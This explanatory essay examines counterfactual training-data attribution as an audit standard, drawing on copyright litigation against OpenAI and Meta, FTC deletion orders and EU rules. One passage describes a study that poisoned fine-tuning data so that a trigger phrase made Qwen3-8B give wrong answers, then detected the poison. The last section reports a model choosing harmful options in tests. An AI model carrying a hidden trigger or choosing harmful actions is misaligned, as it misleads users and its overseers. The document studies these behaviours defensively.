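# The never-trained-on-it counterfactual as an audit standard for AI models

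## The question and the choices that give it a definite answer

When people blame an AI model for something it produces, they can test whether particular training data was responsible by asking what the model would have been like without that data. The factual model is the one the developer trained, and the counterfactual model is the one the same training process would have produced without the data in question. Auditors, regulators and courts could in principle demand evidence about the difference between the two. Researchers in the field of training data attribution already estimate such differences, mostly to debug models or choose better data.

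A lawsuit shows how the question comes up. In June 2023 the novelists Mona Awad and Paul Tremblay sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Winshel (2023) explains in *Authors File Complaint Against OpenAI for Copyright Infringement* that they noticed ChatGPT could summarise their novels and inferred that OpenAI had trained it on them. Their complaint, quoted in Fox Business' *Authors sue OpenAI for copyright infringement, claim ChatGPT unlawfully 'ingested' their books*, called the summaries "something only possible if ChatGPT was trained on" the works. That doesn't quite follow, because the web has many reviews and plot summaries of popular novels, and a model trained only on those might summarise the novels well.

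It is easy to run three questions together here:

- Did the developer use the book in training?
- Does the model's output resemble the book?
- Would the model behave differently if the book had never been in the training data?

Good records can settle whether the developer used the book. In the authors' case against OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan, the plaintiffs' brief covers 194 works. That brief, the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), states that the defendants do not dispute the copying. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the company trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on compilations from Library Genesis, a site that distributes pirated books, but used nothing downloaded from there for the other five models in the case.

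Measuring resemblance means comparing texts. OpenAI, a party to the lawsuit, says that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs, or seven in ten million, reproduced content from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words at a time. This figure concerns verbatim text, so it has little bearing on whether the books made the model better at writing novels.

The authors make a claim of that last kind when they argue that the models can generate competing books because OpenAI trained them on high-quality writing like theirs. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT's summaries are no different from ones anyone can read online for free. Both are partly claims about what the model would have been without the books, and neither the training records nor a side-by-side reading of the texts can settle them. The judge need not settle them in those terms. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright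 Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the key issue as whether the training was fair use. Another federal judge decided that issue in Meta's favour in the *Kadrey v. Meta* *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. The parties finished their briefs in November 2026, and the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) gives a hearing as the next step.

Experimental evidence suggests that knowing where data came from is a poor guide to its effect on a model. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 5,000 artificial tasks and kept a full record of how they had generated each one. When they compared several attribution methods, one method's top picks contained the most tasks of the relevant type, but removing a different method's picks and retraining made the most difference.

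### What happens in a training run

OpenAI's brief describes how a language model is made, and its outline is standard. The model is in effect a very large formula whose behaviour depends on numerical settings called weights. There may be trillions of weights, and they start out as random numbers. Training then repeats the same steps millions of times. The program takes an excerpt of text, such as "drink red wine with", and uses the current weights to compute a probability for each possible next word, such as 35% for "chicken" and 20% for "beef". It compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next, then adjusts the weights so that this word would have received a slightly higher probability. A training run is the whole process from random weights to finished model.

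The loss measures how far a prediction missed. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next word. If that word was "chicken", the loss is −ln 0.35, or about 1.05. If it was "beef", the loss is about 1.61. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. Developers average the loss over many words and also measure it on text they kept out of training, where a low loss suggests that the model has picked up general patterns. A benchmark is a cruder measure. It is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and the score is typically the share the model gets right.

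A training run sets at least two things at random, the initial weights and the order of the excerpts. Computers generate this randomness from a starting number called the seed, so training on the same data with a different seed will produce a somewhat different model. Differences between models trained on identical data, whether from seeds or from hardware, are called training noise.

Training on each excerpt from *Bunny* slightly changes a great many weights, and millions of other updates add to those changes, so nobody can determine what the book contributed by inspecting the finished model. The question is therefore about how two models differ.

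### The effect of leaving something out

Some notation makes the comparison exact. Let D be the full training dataset and S the removal set, meaning the exact items that the counterfactual leaves out. Let A be the training process, which turns a dataset into a model and includes everything apart from the data, such as the size of the network and the number of training steps. Finally, let φ be the behaviour measure, which turns a model into a number. It could be the loss on a page of *Bunny* or a score on a benchmark. Then:

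effect = φ(A(D without S)) − φ(A(D))

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses almost the same symbols. The sign of an effect depends on what φ measures. Data that helped the model has a positive effect if φ is a loss, because the model predicts worse without it, but a negative effect if φ is a benchmark score. Some papers also subtract in the opposite order, so "+0.3" in an expert's report means little unless the expert defines it.

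For example, a model that predicts the mean of its training data predicts 8 when trained on the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 20. Retrained without the 20, it predicts 4, so the effect of removing the 20 is 4 − 8 = −4.

The same calculation works for the other numbers. The last column of the table below uses a different behaviour measure, the squared error of the prediction when the true value is 5. For the factual model that error is (8 − 5)² = 9.

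| Number removed | New prediction | Effect on the prediction | Effect on the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | +2 | +16 |
| 4 | 9.33 | +1.33 | +9.78 |
| 6 | 8.67 | +0.67 | +4.44 |
| 20 | 4 | −4 | −8 |

The 20 has the largest effect on the prediction, but the 2 has the largest effect on the error, twice that of the 20. The table involves no approximation or randomness apart from rounding, so this difference comes from the choice of measure.

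The answer also depends on which items are removed together. Removing both the 2 and the 20 gives a prediction of 5, an effect of −3, whereas their separate effects add up to −2. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that scoring items one by one and picking the top scorers ignores interactions among them. In the authors' case, removing one novel, removing the 194 works in the suit, and removing every book in the training data are three different counterfactuals. The authors' argument about writing "like" theirs seems closest to the last. It could be true of all books together even if the effect of any one author's work was too small to detect.

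### Three choices that fix the question

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that a question about influence has no definite answer until someone has made three choices, which together they call a specification.

One choice is which behaviour to ask about. A model might predict the text of *Bunny* well, correctly answer questions about its plot, or write in something like Awad's voice, and each needs its own measure.

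Another choice is the intervention, meaning the change made to the data. An analyst could delete the book, delete it along with its reviews, or keep it but give it less weight. These changes can have different effects. In the four-number example, giving the 20 half its normal weight moves the prediction to 22 ÷ 3.5, or about 6.29. The effect is about −1.71, less than half the effect of removing the 20.

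The remaining choice is the training process that follows the change. An analyst could retrain from the beginning or adjust the finished model. Suppose the process in the example starts at 8 and moves halfway to the mean of the three remaining numbers. It ends at 6, so the effect is −2.

Even "retrain in the same way" is ambiguous. With data missing, the developer can keep the same number of training steps, so that the remaining items come up more often, or keep the same number of passes through the data and take fewer steps. Bouadi and colleagues kept the number of steps the same. Some models also learn partly from data that their own earlier behaviour generated. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing one early item can then change everything the model sees later. Whoever poses the question has to decide whether those later changes count.

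Li and colleagues tested how much the three choices matter on Fashion-MNIST, a standard dataset of small clothing images. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose training has only one best solution. This removed the effect of randomness in training, so they could compute influence accurately and attribute differences between rankings to the question being asked. They trained on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 of them by influence on each of 1,000 test images. Then they changed one choice at a time and measured how well the new ranking agreed with the old one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

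| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Overlap in top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss vs lead over the strongest wrong class | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behaviour | Loss vs raw score of one class | 0.408 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal vs very slight extra weight | 0.980 | 94% |
| Intervention | Removal vs much larger extra weight | 0.771 | 59% |
| Training process | One further training step vs five | 0.957 | 91% |
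| Training process | One further step vs settling at a new optimum | 0.043 | 38% |

Some of these changes have little or no effect on the ranking. Five training steps give nearly the same ranking as one, and a fourth behaviour measure gave exactly the same ranking as the loss, because the two always rise and fall together. But the two rankings compared in the last row barely agree. Their τ of 0.043 means that they put a given pair of images in the same order about 52% of the time. They also agreed on whether an image raised or lowered the measure in only 52% of cases, barely better than chance.

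A classifier of clothing pictures is very different from ChatGPT. The paper repeats the exercise with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, and finds much the same pattern for behaviour and training process. The disagreement was worse for the intervention, where the rankings from removal and from extra weight were practically unrelated.

They also tried a real language model, Qwen3-8B, for which they could not feasibly compute exact influence. They trained it further on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which they had poisoned so that a certain phrase in a certain context would trigger a wrong answer. They then used an attribution method called TracIn to find the poisoned examples. TracIn adds up how much each example changed the behaviour measure over saved stages of training. When the measure was the model's score for the answer letter, TracIn scored 0.872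 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing got 0.105. It scored only 0.104 when the measure was the loss on the written explanation, because the poison had changed the answers but not the explanations. After the researchers removed the top tenth of examples in the successful ranking, the phrase produced the wrong answer 5.3% of the time, down from 80.9%.

In a companion test, the authors corrupted some explanations but left their answers correct, and the loss on the explanation did better than the answer score. The answer score is therefore not always the better measure.

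Li and colleagues use these results to separate two reasons why attribution methods disagree. In a specification mismatch, the methods answer different questions, while in an approximation error, a method answers the intended question badly. In the four-number example, one analyst could report −4 for the 20 by measuring the prediction and another could report −8 by measuring the squared error, and both would be right. An analyst who reported −3.5 for the prediction would be making an approximation error. If two methods share a specification and still disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement isn't enough to tell which.

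This distinction matters in a legal dispute because two experts could give opposite accounts of how a book affected a model, and both could have calculated correctly. It seems wise for whoever orders an audit to set the specification before anyone computes anything. Otherwise each side can look for the measure that suits it.

### The average model or this particular one

The specification also has to account for the seed, because φ(A(D)) isn't a single number if the same data can lead to different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run as a draw from a probability distribution over models that is determined by the dataset. The spread can be wide. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), one behaviour measured 1.000, 0.400 and 0.700 in three runs that differed only in their seeds.

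The question "what would the model have been without the data?" has at least two meanings. It can ask about the training process, in which case the answer is how far apart the averages would be if the developer trained many models with the data and many without it. It can also ask about the existing model, in which case the answer is the model that the same run would have produced without the data, starting from the same initial weights and keeping the remaining data in the same order.

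The answers can differ a lot. Suppose three seeds give benchmark scores of 60, 50 and 70 with the data, and 55, 52 and 58 without it. Removing the data lowers the average score by 5 points. But if the developer released the third model, removal would have lowered that model's score by 12 points, and if the developer released the second, removal would have raised its score by 2.

Ilyas and Engstrom argue that earlier attribution methods could only address the average. When such a method tries to predict the result of a single retraining, its error combines inaccuracy that a better method could reduce with training noise, which no method can predict from the data because the data did not cause it. They remove the noise by fixing every random choice in advance, so that any change in the model comes from the change in the data. Running a perfect method for particular models over many seeds would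 also give the average, but the average is not enough to determine the result for a particular model. In the example above, nobody could tell from the average of −5 that the third model would have lost 12.

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) says that research papers often confuse the two, and that this matters because data that comes later in training has more influence on the finished model. If *Bunny* came up near the end of the actual run, holding the order fixed would give it a larger effect than reshuffling and averaging would.

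The average also doesn't capture everything about the training process. In a small example by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the results vary far more from run to run. An auditor worried about a rare failure might care more about this change in variability.

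An analyst can also study a particular model without retraining it. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes a design that lets the analyst look up which internal components a training example and an output share, and then interfere with those components. This helps explain how the existing model works, but it doesn't establish what training would have produced without the example, because retraining could have changed the components themselves.

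Which meaning an audit should use depends on the accusation. If the complaint is about harm from a specific product, that particular model is the natural subject, and an average over models that nobody released is indirect evidence at best. If the dispute is about a practice, such as whether training on novels makes models better at fiction and what a licence would be worth, the average seems more relevant, because the price shouldn't depend on the luck of one training run. The question about a particular model is also harder for outsiders to check, because it requires the original seed, data order and software, which normally only the developer has.

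Bouadi and colleagues use a sensible compromise to estimate the average. They train each pair of models, one with the data and one without, from the same seed, and average the differences over pairs. Some of the noise should cancel within each pair. The result is still an average, though, and auditors who use it need to report it as one.

### Routes to an answer

The methods for estimating an effect come with specifications of their own. Li and colleagues list leave-one-out as removal followed by retraining, for instance, while influence functions make an infinitesimal change to an item's weight and let the model settle nearby. An auditor therefore has to check that a method fits the question. The main routes are these:

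- Retrain the model without the removal set and compare the two models directly.
- Remove one item at a time and retrain each time, which gives every item's leave-one-out effect.
- Train many models on different subsets of the data and fit a simple function, called a datamodel, that predicts behaviour from which items were in the training set.
- Take the finished model and compute an influence function, an estimate based on derivatives of how the behaviour would change if an item counted slightly more or less.
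- Compute that derivative exactly through every step of the training run, as Ilyas and Engstrom do.
- Build the model so that the developer can take out the components that learned from particular data, or edit a finished model until it resembles one that never had the data, which is known as unlearning.

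## What courts and regulators have asked for so far

One American judge has described the comparison between a model trained on certain books and a model trained without them, although nobody in the case produced the second model. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta over its Llama language models. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books from shadow libraries, websites that offer books for free regardless of copyright. On 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court for the Northern District of California ruled that training Llama on the books was fair use. He also wrote that companies in Meta's position would often lose if the authors brought better evidence.

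### The baseline in Kadrey v. Meta

Fair use is a defence for people who copy without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, Chhabria treated the market effect as the most important. He found that Meta had copied the books for a purpose very different from their own, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm. He considered three ways in which the training might have harmed them:

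- Llama might reproduce the books. Neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them.
- The authors might lose fees for licensing their books as training data. Chhabria held that the law doesn't entitle them to this market, because otherwise anyone who copied without paying would have caused harm simply by not paying.
- Llama might help people produce a flood of new books that compete with the originals without copying them. He called this market dilution and thought it could win many future cases.

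The counterfactual model is relevant to dilution because a model never trained on copyrighted books might still produce romance novels, and the authors could hardly blame those novels on the copying. Chhabria therefore wrote that the right comparison was with "a world where LLMs weren't trained on copyrighted books", not with a world without language models.

Chhabria specified most of the counterfactual. The removal set is every copyrighted book, and the behaviour is the ability to generate books that compete with them. He said less about the training process. He assumed "all else equal", which leaves open whether the developer would have replaced the books with more web pages or trained on less text.

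He then inferred the effect without any experiment. The parties had submitted plenty of evidence that training on books makes models more creative and better at writing long texts. He also cited Meta's own expert witness, Lyle Ungar, for the point that models improve with more text. He concluded that a model limited to public domain books would presumably lag well behind. That seems a reasonable guess about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't give the size, and a model could lag on many tasks and still write romance novels that people buy.

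The authors lost because they had barely argued dilution. They left it out of their complaint and their own motion, and later offered only a brief expert discussion of reports that AI-generated books were flooding Amazon. Chhabria asked whether Llama could write such books, whether they would compete with these authors, and how many sales they would take. He also asked how this threat compared with the threat the authors would face if developers couldn't copy the books, and found "no hint of that" in their briefs or evidence.

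Meta presented evidence from an expert who found no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books after Meta released Llama 3. The authors objected that he had looked at only eight weeks, had used sales ranks instead of sales, and had conceded that the full effect wouldn't show up so soon. Comparing sales before and after the release also measures the effect of Llama 3 as a whole, which Chhabria had called the wrong comparison for dilution. The evidence still helps Meta somewhat, because if the whole model had no effect on sales, whatever it gained from the books probably had none either. But eight weeks of sales ranks are weak evidence about the long run.

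Who bears the burden of proof matters to anyone hoping to use a counterfactual model in court. Fair use is a defence, so Meta formally had to prove it. But once Meta had offered evidence of no harm, Chhabria expected the authors to answer with their own. In practice, this puts the burden on people who have neither the training data nor the computers. To send the issue to trial, the authors needed only some evidence of dilution that a jury could have used to find for them. An experiment on small models, trained with and without copyrighted books, might well have been enough.

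Other judges may see no need for the comparison. Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared competition from AI-generated works to the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write, which he said copyright law does not try to prevent. On that view, even a perfect counterfactual model would prove nothing about market harm. The *Kadrey* litigation has continued, and Meta (2026) opposed a motion to allow an early appeal of part of it.

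Chhabria mentioned retraining only once, as a remedy, when he noted that the authors had not asked for a preliminary injunction requiring Meta to retrain Llama without their books. That injunction would have produced a counterfactual model, but the model would have left out only thirteen people's books, which is the wrong set to remove for measuring market dilution.

Chhabria's baseline also has a subtler problem, because he predicted that developers would mostly find a way to buy licences if training on copyrighted books required permission. Meta would then have trained Llama on many of the same books, and Llama would compete with authors about as well as it does now, except that the authors would have been paid. Asking what would have happened if the developer had followed the law can therefore give a different answer from asking what would have happened if the model had never seen the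 books. Retraining the model without the books helps answer only the second question.

### Where the 0.06% figure fits in

One of Meta's expert witnesses said that a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06% on standard benchmarks, and called this "a meaningless change no different from noise". The computer scientist Nick Vincent reproduces the *Vanity Fair* passage that reports this in a blog post from April 2025.

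Meta used this sort of evidence to argue that it could not have harmed a market for licensing books as training data, because no such market could form. Its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) cites Ungar's declaration for the claim that any individual book contributes negligibly to a model. Meta reasoned that if one book is worth almost nothing as training data, nobody will pay enough for it to cover the cost of negotiating with its author, and a developer would need hundreds of thousands of such negotiations or more.

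The quoted figure is for a removal set of one book and uses benchmark scores as the behaviour measure, but the size of the model, the benchmarks, and the number of training runs are not given. It is also unclear whether 0.06% means percentage points or a fraction of the original score. If it means percentage points, it is less than one question on a 1,000-question test. The score from a single run on such a test can't change by less than one question unless it stays the same, so the limit presumably comes from larger tests or some kind of average.

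A change this small is hard to distinguish from training noise, which could easily be larger. Separating the two would take a great many runs. But failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, and this matters when there are many books. Suppose each book improved a benchmark score by 0.0006 percentage points, a hundredth of the expert's limit. No affordable experiment on one book would detect this, yet if the effects simply added up, 10,000 books would improve the score by six points. Real effects don't add up so neatly, but we clearly can't infer much about the effect of a whole library from a result for one book.

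Vincent makes the related criticism that the figure is relevant only if every author would bargain alone. At the other extreme, if everyone who created training data bargained together, their data would account for all of the model's performance. He doesn't think any technical method can determine the right group size for a lawsuit or a market, because it depends on how well creators can organise. He would rather see values calculated for firms, interest groups and whole sectors of the economy. He also agrees with the AI researcher Lucas Beyer that such numbers mean little without details such as the model's scale and how much results vary between experiments.

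The *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) gives much the same answer in a footnote, which says that Meta's argument about low "marginal value" ignores collective licences, in which publishers gather permission from many authors and sell it in bulk. The plaintiffs disputed what follows from the number but did not challenge the number itself. Meta then told the judge that they had offered no direct rebuttal.

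Chhabria didn't need to settle the dispute over whether a licensing market could form, because he had already ruled that the authors were not entitled to that market. But he said he expected developers to want licences for large numbers of books at once, even if a single book was worth too little to negotiate over.

The figure is also of little use for assessing dilution, which requires a larger removal set. Benchmark scores are a doubtful measure of whether a model can write a saleable novel, and they may not even be a good measure of what a model has learned from books. Sag's *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* describes a study by Jia and Nagaraj that masked the name of a character or other entity in short passages from 12,916 books and asked models to fill it in. They estimated how much models had gained from Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta also used. The gain was about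 21–23% for OpenAI's GPT models and 7–9% for several others, including a large version of Llama, but they detected none for a small version of Llama. The gains were larger for less popular books, which makes sense if the web contains fewer reviews and summaries of them.

Sag disputes these results, and filling in names is very different from writing novels. The percentages also can't be compared directly with the 0.06%, because Jia and Nagaraj studied a whole collection, while Meta's witness studied a single book. Still, their study suggests that a measure closely tied to particular books can detect something a general benchmark would miss.

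### Meta's own experiments

The lawsuit revealed comparisons that Meta had made for its own purposes. In 2022, according to the *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment*, Meta downloaded more than two million works of fiction from Library Genesis to find out whether books were valuable enough as training data to license. According to an internal message, results from December showed "the upside from using these is negligible", while the legal limitations were significant. Meta decided not to train on that copy, but reversed its decision the following spring and trained on Library Genesis.

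This is arguably better evidence for Meta than the 0.06% figure, since it concerns millions of novels instead of one. But the employee who wrote the message didn't say there how "negligible" was measured, and other employees clearly thought books were worth having. In a message that Chhabria quoted, one called them the "best resources we can think of". The authors brought up the 2022 test for a different reason. They argued that it showed some of Meta's copying had nothing to do with training Llama. Chhabria disagreed and called the test a reasonable first step towards training a model.

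Meta later ran more systematic experiments. *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), a Business Insider article, reports that the company used ablation to find out how particular data improved Llama. Ablation means changing one part of a system and measuring the effect on the whole. dev.ua's *Court documents reveal Meta's secret experiments in AI training* (2025) adds that Meta replaced some training data with books from Library Genesis.

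Replacing data is different from deleting it. If Meta replaced web pages with books and scores went up, the result would help an engineer choose between the two, but it wouldn't show how much worse the model would be if the books were removed and not replaced. A court that wanted to use the results would need to know what Meta had taken out.

Even so, the experiments suggest that evidence about a source's effect can be produced without a hugely expensive new training run. Developers make such comparisons to decide what to buy and what to train on. The authors also cited a 100-page digest of near-continuous tests on pirated datasets between March 2024 and February 2025. A court can obtain such records through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, without ordering any new training. It would then have to check whether the developer had tested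 the question before the court, and whether it had handed over the unfavorable experiments as well as the favorable ones.

### Deletion without proof of effect

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has used a much blunter remedy. Since 2019 it has required several companies to delete models or algorithms built with improperly obtained data, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. An early order was against Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that harvested data from Facebook users. It covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data.

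In 2021 the Commission settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the Commission, the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had used millions of facial images from those photos to develop its technology. Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos, and some of the underlying data.

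In 2022 the Commission settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over its weight-loss app Kurbo. The Commission alleged that the app had collected information from children without properly notifying their parents and getting their consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any models or algorithms developed at least partly with that information. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted similar terms over the face recognition system it used to look for shoplifters, and a five-year ban on using such technology for surveillance.

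To apply wording like this, the Commission needs to establish only that the company used the data to develop the model, not that the data improved the model or changed it at all. If Meta had been subject to an order in these terms, its 0.06% figure would have been no defence, because the order would cover a model developed even partly with a single book. A provenance record, which documents what went into training, would be enough to establish whether the company used the data.

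A simple order to destroy the model spares a regulator a battle between experts over measures and seeds. It also stops a company from keeping the benefits of data it should never have had just because those benefits are hard to measure. But the remedy can be far out of proportion to the data's effect on the model. Destroying a large language model because of a few thousand documents would be much harder to justify than destroying a small model for predicting children's weight loss. The companies in these cases settled, so the orders don't show how a judge would treat that objection if a company fought it.

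A company that deletes its model can train a new one on the data it is still allowed to use. The new model would be close to a counterfactual model if the company kept everything else the same. But the company would already have destroyed the original model, so nobody could compare the two. A regulator that wanted to learn how the data had affected the original model would have to measure that model's behaviour, or keep a secure copy, before enforcing the deletion.

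### What European data protection authorities look for

In Europe the question arises under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal basis for using personal data. In 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large American technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for guidance on AI models. That December the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which covers, among other things, what happens to a model after a developer has unlawfully trained it on personal data.

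Much depends on whether the model is anonymous. Under the Board's test, the probability that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and the probability that they could obtain it by querying the model, must both be insignificant, taking into account any means reasonably likely to be used. The opinion lists resistance to several kinds of attack as relevant evidence, including membership inference, which tries to determine whether a person's data was in the training set, and attempts to make the model regurgitate its training data.

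These tests apply to the model that was actually trained, and their results may not match how different the model would have been without the data. A model might learn how people write complaints to their landlords from a million forum posts, and write much better complaints as a result, without being able to reveal anything about the people who posted. It could be anonymous even though the data had a large effect. Another model might fail the test because it repeats one person's telephone number, even though it otherwise behaves exactly as it would have without that data.

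If the model is anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation, so the unlawful training should not make its later use unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, authorities have to look at the circumstances. When the developer uses the model, they consider whether the lack of a legal basis for training also affects that use. When a different company deploys it, they consider whether that company appropriately checked how the model was developed.

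The opinion also covers remedies for the unlawful training. Authorities can impose fines, temporarily restrict processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, depending on the facts and on whether the measure is proportionate.

A counterfactual model could plausibly help to judge whether deletion is proportionate. A developer facing deletion might argue that the unlawful data made almost no difference, so destroying the whole model would be excessive. The authority could reply that retraining without the data would then barely reduce performance. The developer would still have to pay for the training run, and for a large model that expense could be its main objection. The Board does not require either side to produce evidence from a counterfactual model, but such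 evidence would make the argument much more precise.

Authorities have often intervened by stopping the use of data. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot. X agreed to suspend its use of posts from 7 May to 1 August of that year, and in September it made the commitment permanent. The Commission opened a formal inquiry into the training in April 2025. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office raised similar concerns with LinkedIn in 2024, and the company suspended training on its British users' data. Such restrictions can keep data out of future models, but they don't measure how the data affected existing ones.

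### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act comes closer to giving a regulator the technical access an audit would need. It requires providers of general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets and list the most heavily used web domains, which for most providers means the top 10% by amount of content collected. An author could learn from the summary that a developer had trained on a certain collection, but probably not whether a certain book was in it, let alone how the book affected the model.

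Providers must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation must describe the training process and the provenance of the data, including how the provider selected it. This could be enough to define a removal set and work out what "the same training process" would mean. Nobody can specify a counterfactual model without that information, so the documentation is valuable even though it does not measure effects.

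The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying. If a developer had already run ablations that bore on compliance, the Commission could plausibly ask for the results. Article 91 less clearly allows it to make a developer spend months producing new ones.

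Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating risks on a European scale. The Office can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. That access covers only the model the company actually has, so an evaluator could measure its behaviour thoroughly and still have no counterfactual model to compare it with. Training one would require the dataset and a great deal of computing power, and Article 92 does not expressly oblige a provider to supply either.

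Article 93 goes further by letting the Commission ask a provider to take steps to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Retraining might conceivably count as a way to reduce a risk. For example, if an evaluation found that a model could give dangerous help with biological weapons, the provider might have to train a new version without certain laboratory manuals. But the purpose would be to make the product safer, and the Commission could judge the new version by its behaviour without working out how much the manuals had contributed to the old one.

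These articles don't clearly rule out retraining, but they don't expressly give the Commission the power to order a counterfactual model as evidence. A provider would have good grounds to challenge such an order, especially if the model was large and the Commission could assess compliance more cheaply.

No court or regulator in these cases ordered a developer to train a counterfactual model as evidence. The closest equivalent in *Kadrey* was a set of experiments Meta had already run for itself. US discovery rules generally entitle a party to existing documents and do not require the other side to create new ones, so an order to retrain would go considerably further than a request for those results.

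## Retraining without the data

Retraining without the removal set is the most direct way to obtain the counterfactual model. By comparing the retrained model with the original, researchers can measure the effect of the removed data without approximation, apart from training noise, so they use this comparison to check cheaper methods. The hard parts are deciding what to leave out and paying for the run.

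### Deciding what to leave out

Suppose an auditor wants to know how ChatGPT would differ if OpenAI had never trained it on *Bunny*. Deleting the file that contains the novel may not be enough, because the training data might also include copies from other sites, long quotations in reviews, plot summaries, and text generated by an earlier AI model that was trained on the book.

Exact copies are the easiest to find. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planned to insert passages into training data and needed to know exactly how often each one appeared, so they first searched the data for existing copies. For passages longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), they looked for matching stretches half as long as the passage, starting at intervals of a quarter of its length. A 200-token passage, for example, gives three overlapping stretches of 100 tokens. They then removed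 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total.

A search like this misses paraphrases, which can teach a model the same facts. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded biographies of invented people, and these models could still supply the people's personal details. When the biographies appeared many times, the larger model was better at recalling details from a name alone if it had trained on paraphrases instead of identical copies. But a model trained on reworded exam questions couldn't answer the originals.

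An auditor may also need to find every mention of a person, and many sentences about Awad will call her "she" or "the author". *LMEnt* (2025) describes a way to find such mentions in English Wikipedia. The method combines the site's own links, software that matches names to database entries, and software that works out what words like "she" refer to. Other languages bring more variants of names and words. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from Persian text. To remove the fact that Einstein worked in physics, they had to search for ten combinations, made from two forms of his name and five of "physics".

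Text written by other AI models is probably the hardest to deal with. It is easy to produce in bulk, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used six existing models to generate nearly 15 million documents for its experiments. If one of the generating models had learned from *Bunny*, some of its stories might draw on the novel without mentioning it, and no search would find them. A strict auditor would have to retrain the generating model without the novel and regenerate all the text. It seems more practical to leave the synthetic text in and state that the measured effect excludes anything the audited model learned from the novel through that text.

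The removal set also depends on the accusation. If the complaint is that OpenAI copied the novel without permission, readers' reviews should probably stay in the training data, because people would have written them anyway. If the complaint is that a model reveals someone's private information, every mention of that information should be removed, whoever wrote it.

### Repeating the run

Removing a single novel leaves only a tiny gap in the training data, perhaps 100,000 tokens out of 15 trillion. But closing the gap would move every later excerpt to a slightly different place in the run, which adds training noise. The developer can avoid this by replacing the novel with unrelated text of the same length. When Wei and colleagues added passages to training data, they similarly inserted each one between two documents and trimmed the surrounding text, so that the runs with and without the passages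 closely matched in order and content.

When the removed set is large, whatever replaces it can affect the result. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI and replaced it by repeating documents sampled from the rest. About 46.5 billion of the 500 billion tokens in the main part of the run were repeats. Their filtered model was therefore trained on less text about AI than the ordinary model, but also on more of some other text.

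A third model can help distinguish the effect of losing particular information from the effect of having less text. Oji and colleagues removed a comparable amount of text at random from a version of their Persian dataset, but kept every sentence that mentioned the people and things in their test facts. If a model trained on this version still gets the facts right and a model trained without the relevant sentences doesn't, having less text can't explain the difference.

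Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining uses huge amounts of general text, midtraining uses a smaller selection of higher-quality or more specialised text, and post-training uses example conversations and judgements about which answers are better. To audit a released product, the developer needs to put the counterfactual model through all of these stages.

Skipping the later training stages can give the wrong answer. Tice and colleagues trained one model with extra invented documents about AI systems misbehaving. Before post-training, it chose the harmful option in 51% of their test questions, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After both models went through the same post-training, it chose the harmful option less often than the ordinary model. They trained each version only once, so noise might explain some of this. But an auditor who had stopped after midtraining would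 have reported an effect in the opposite direction.

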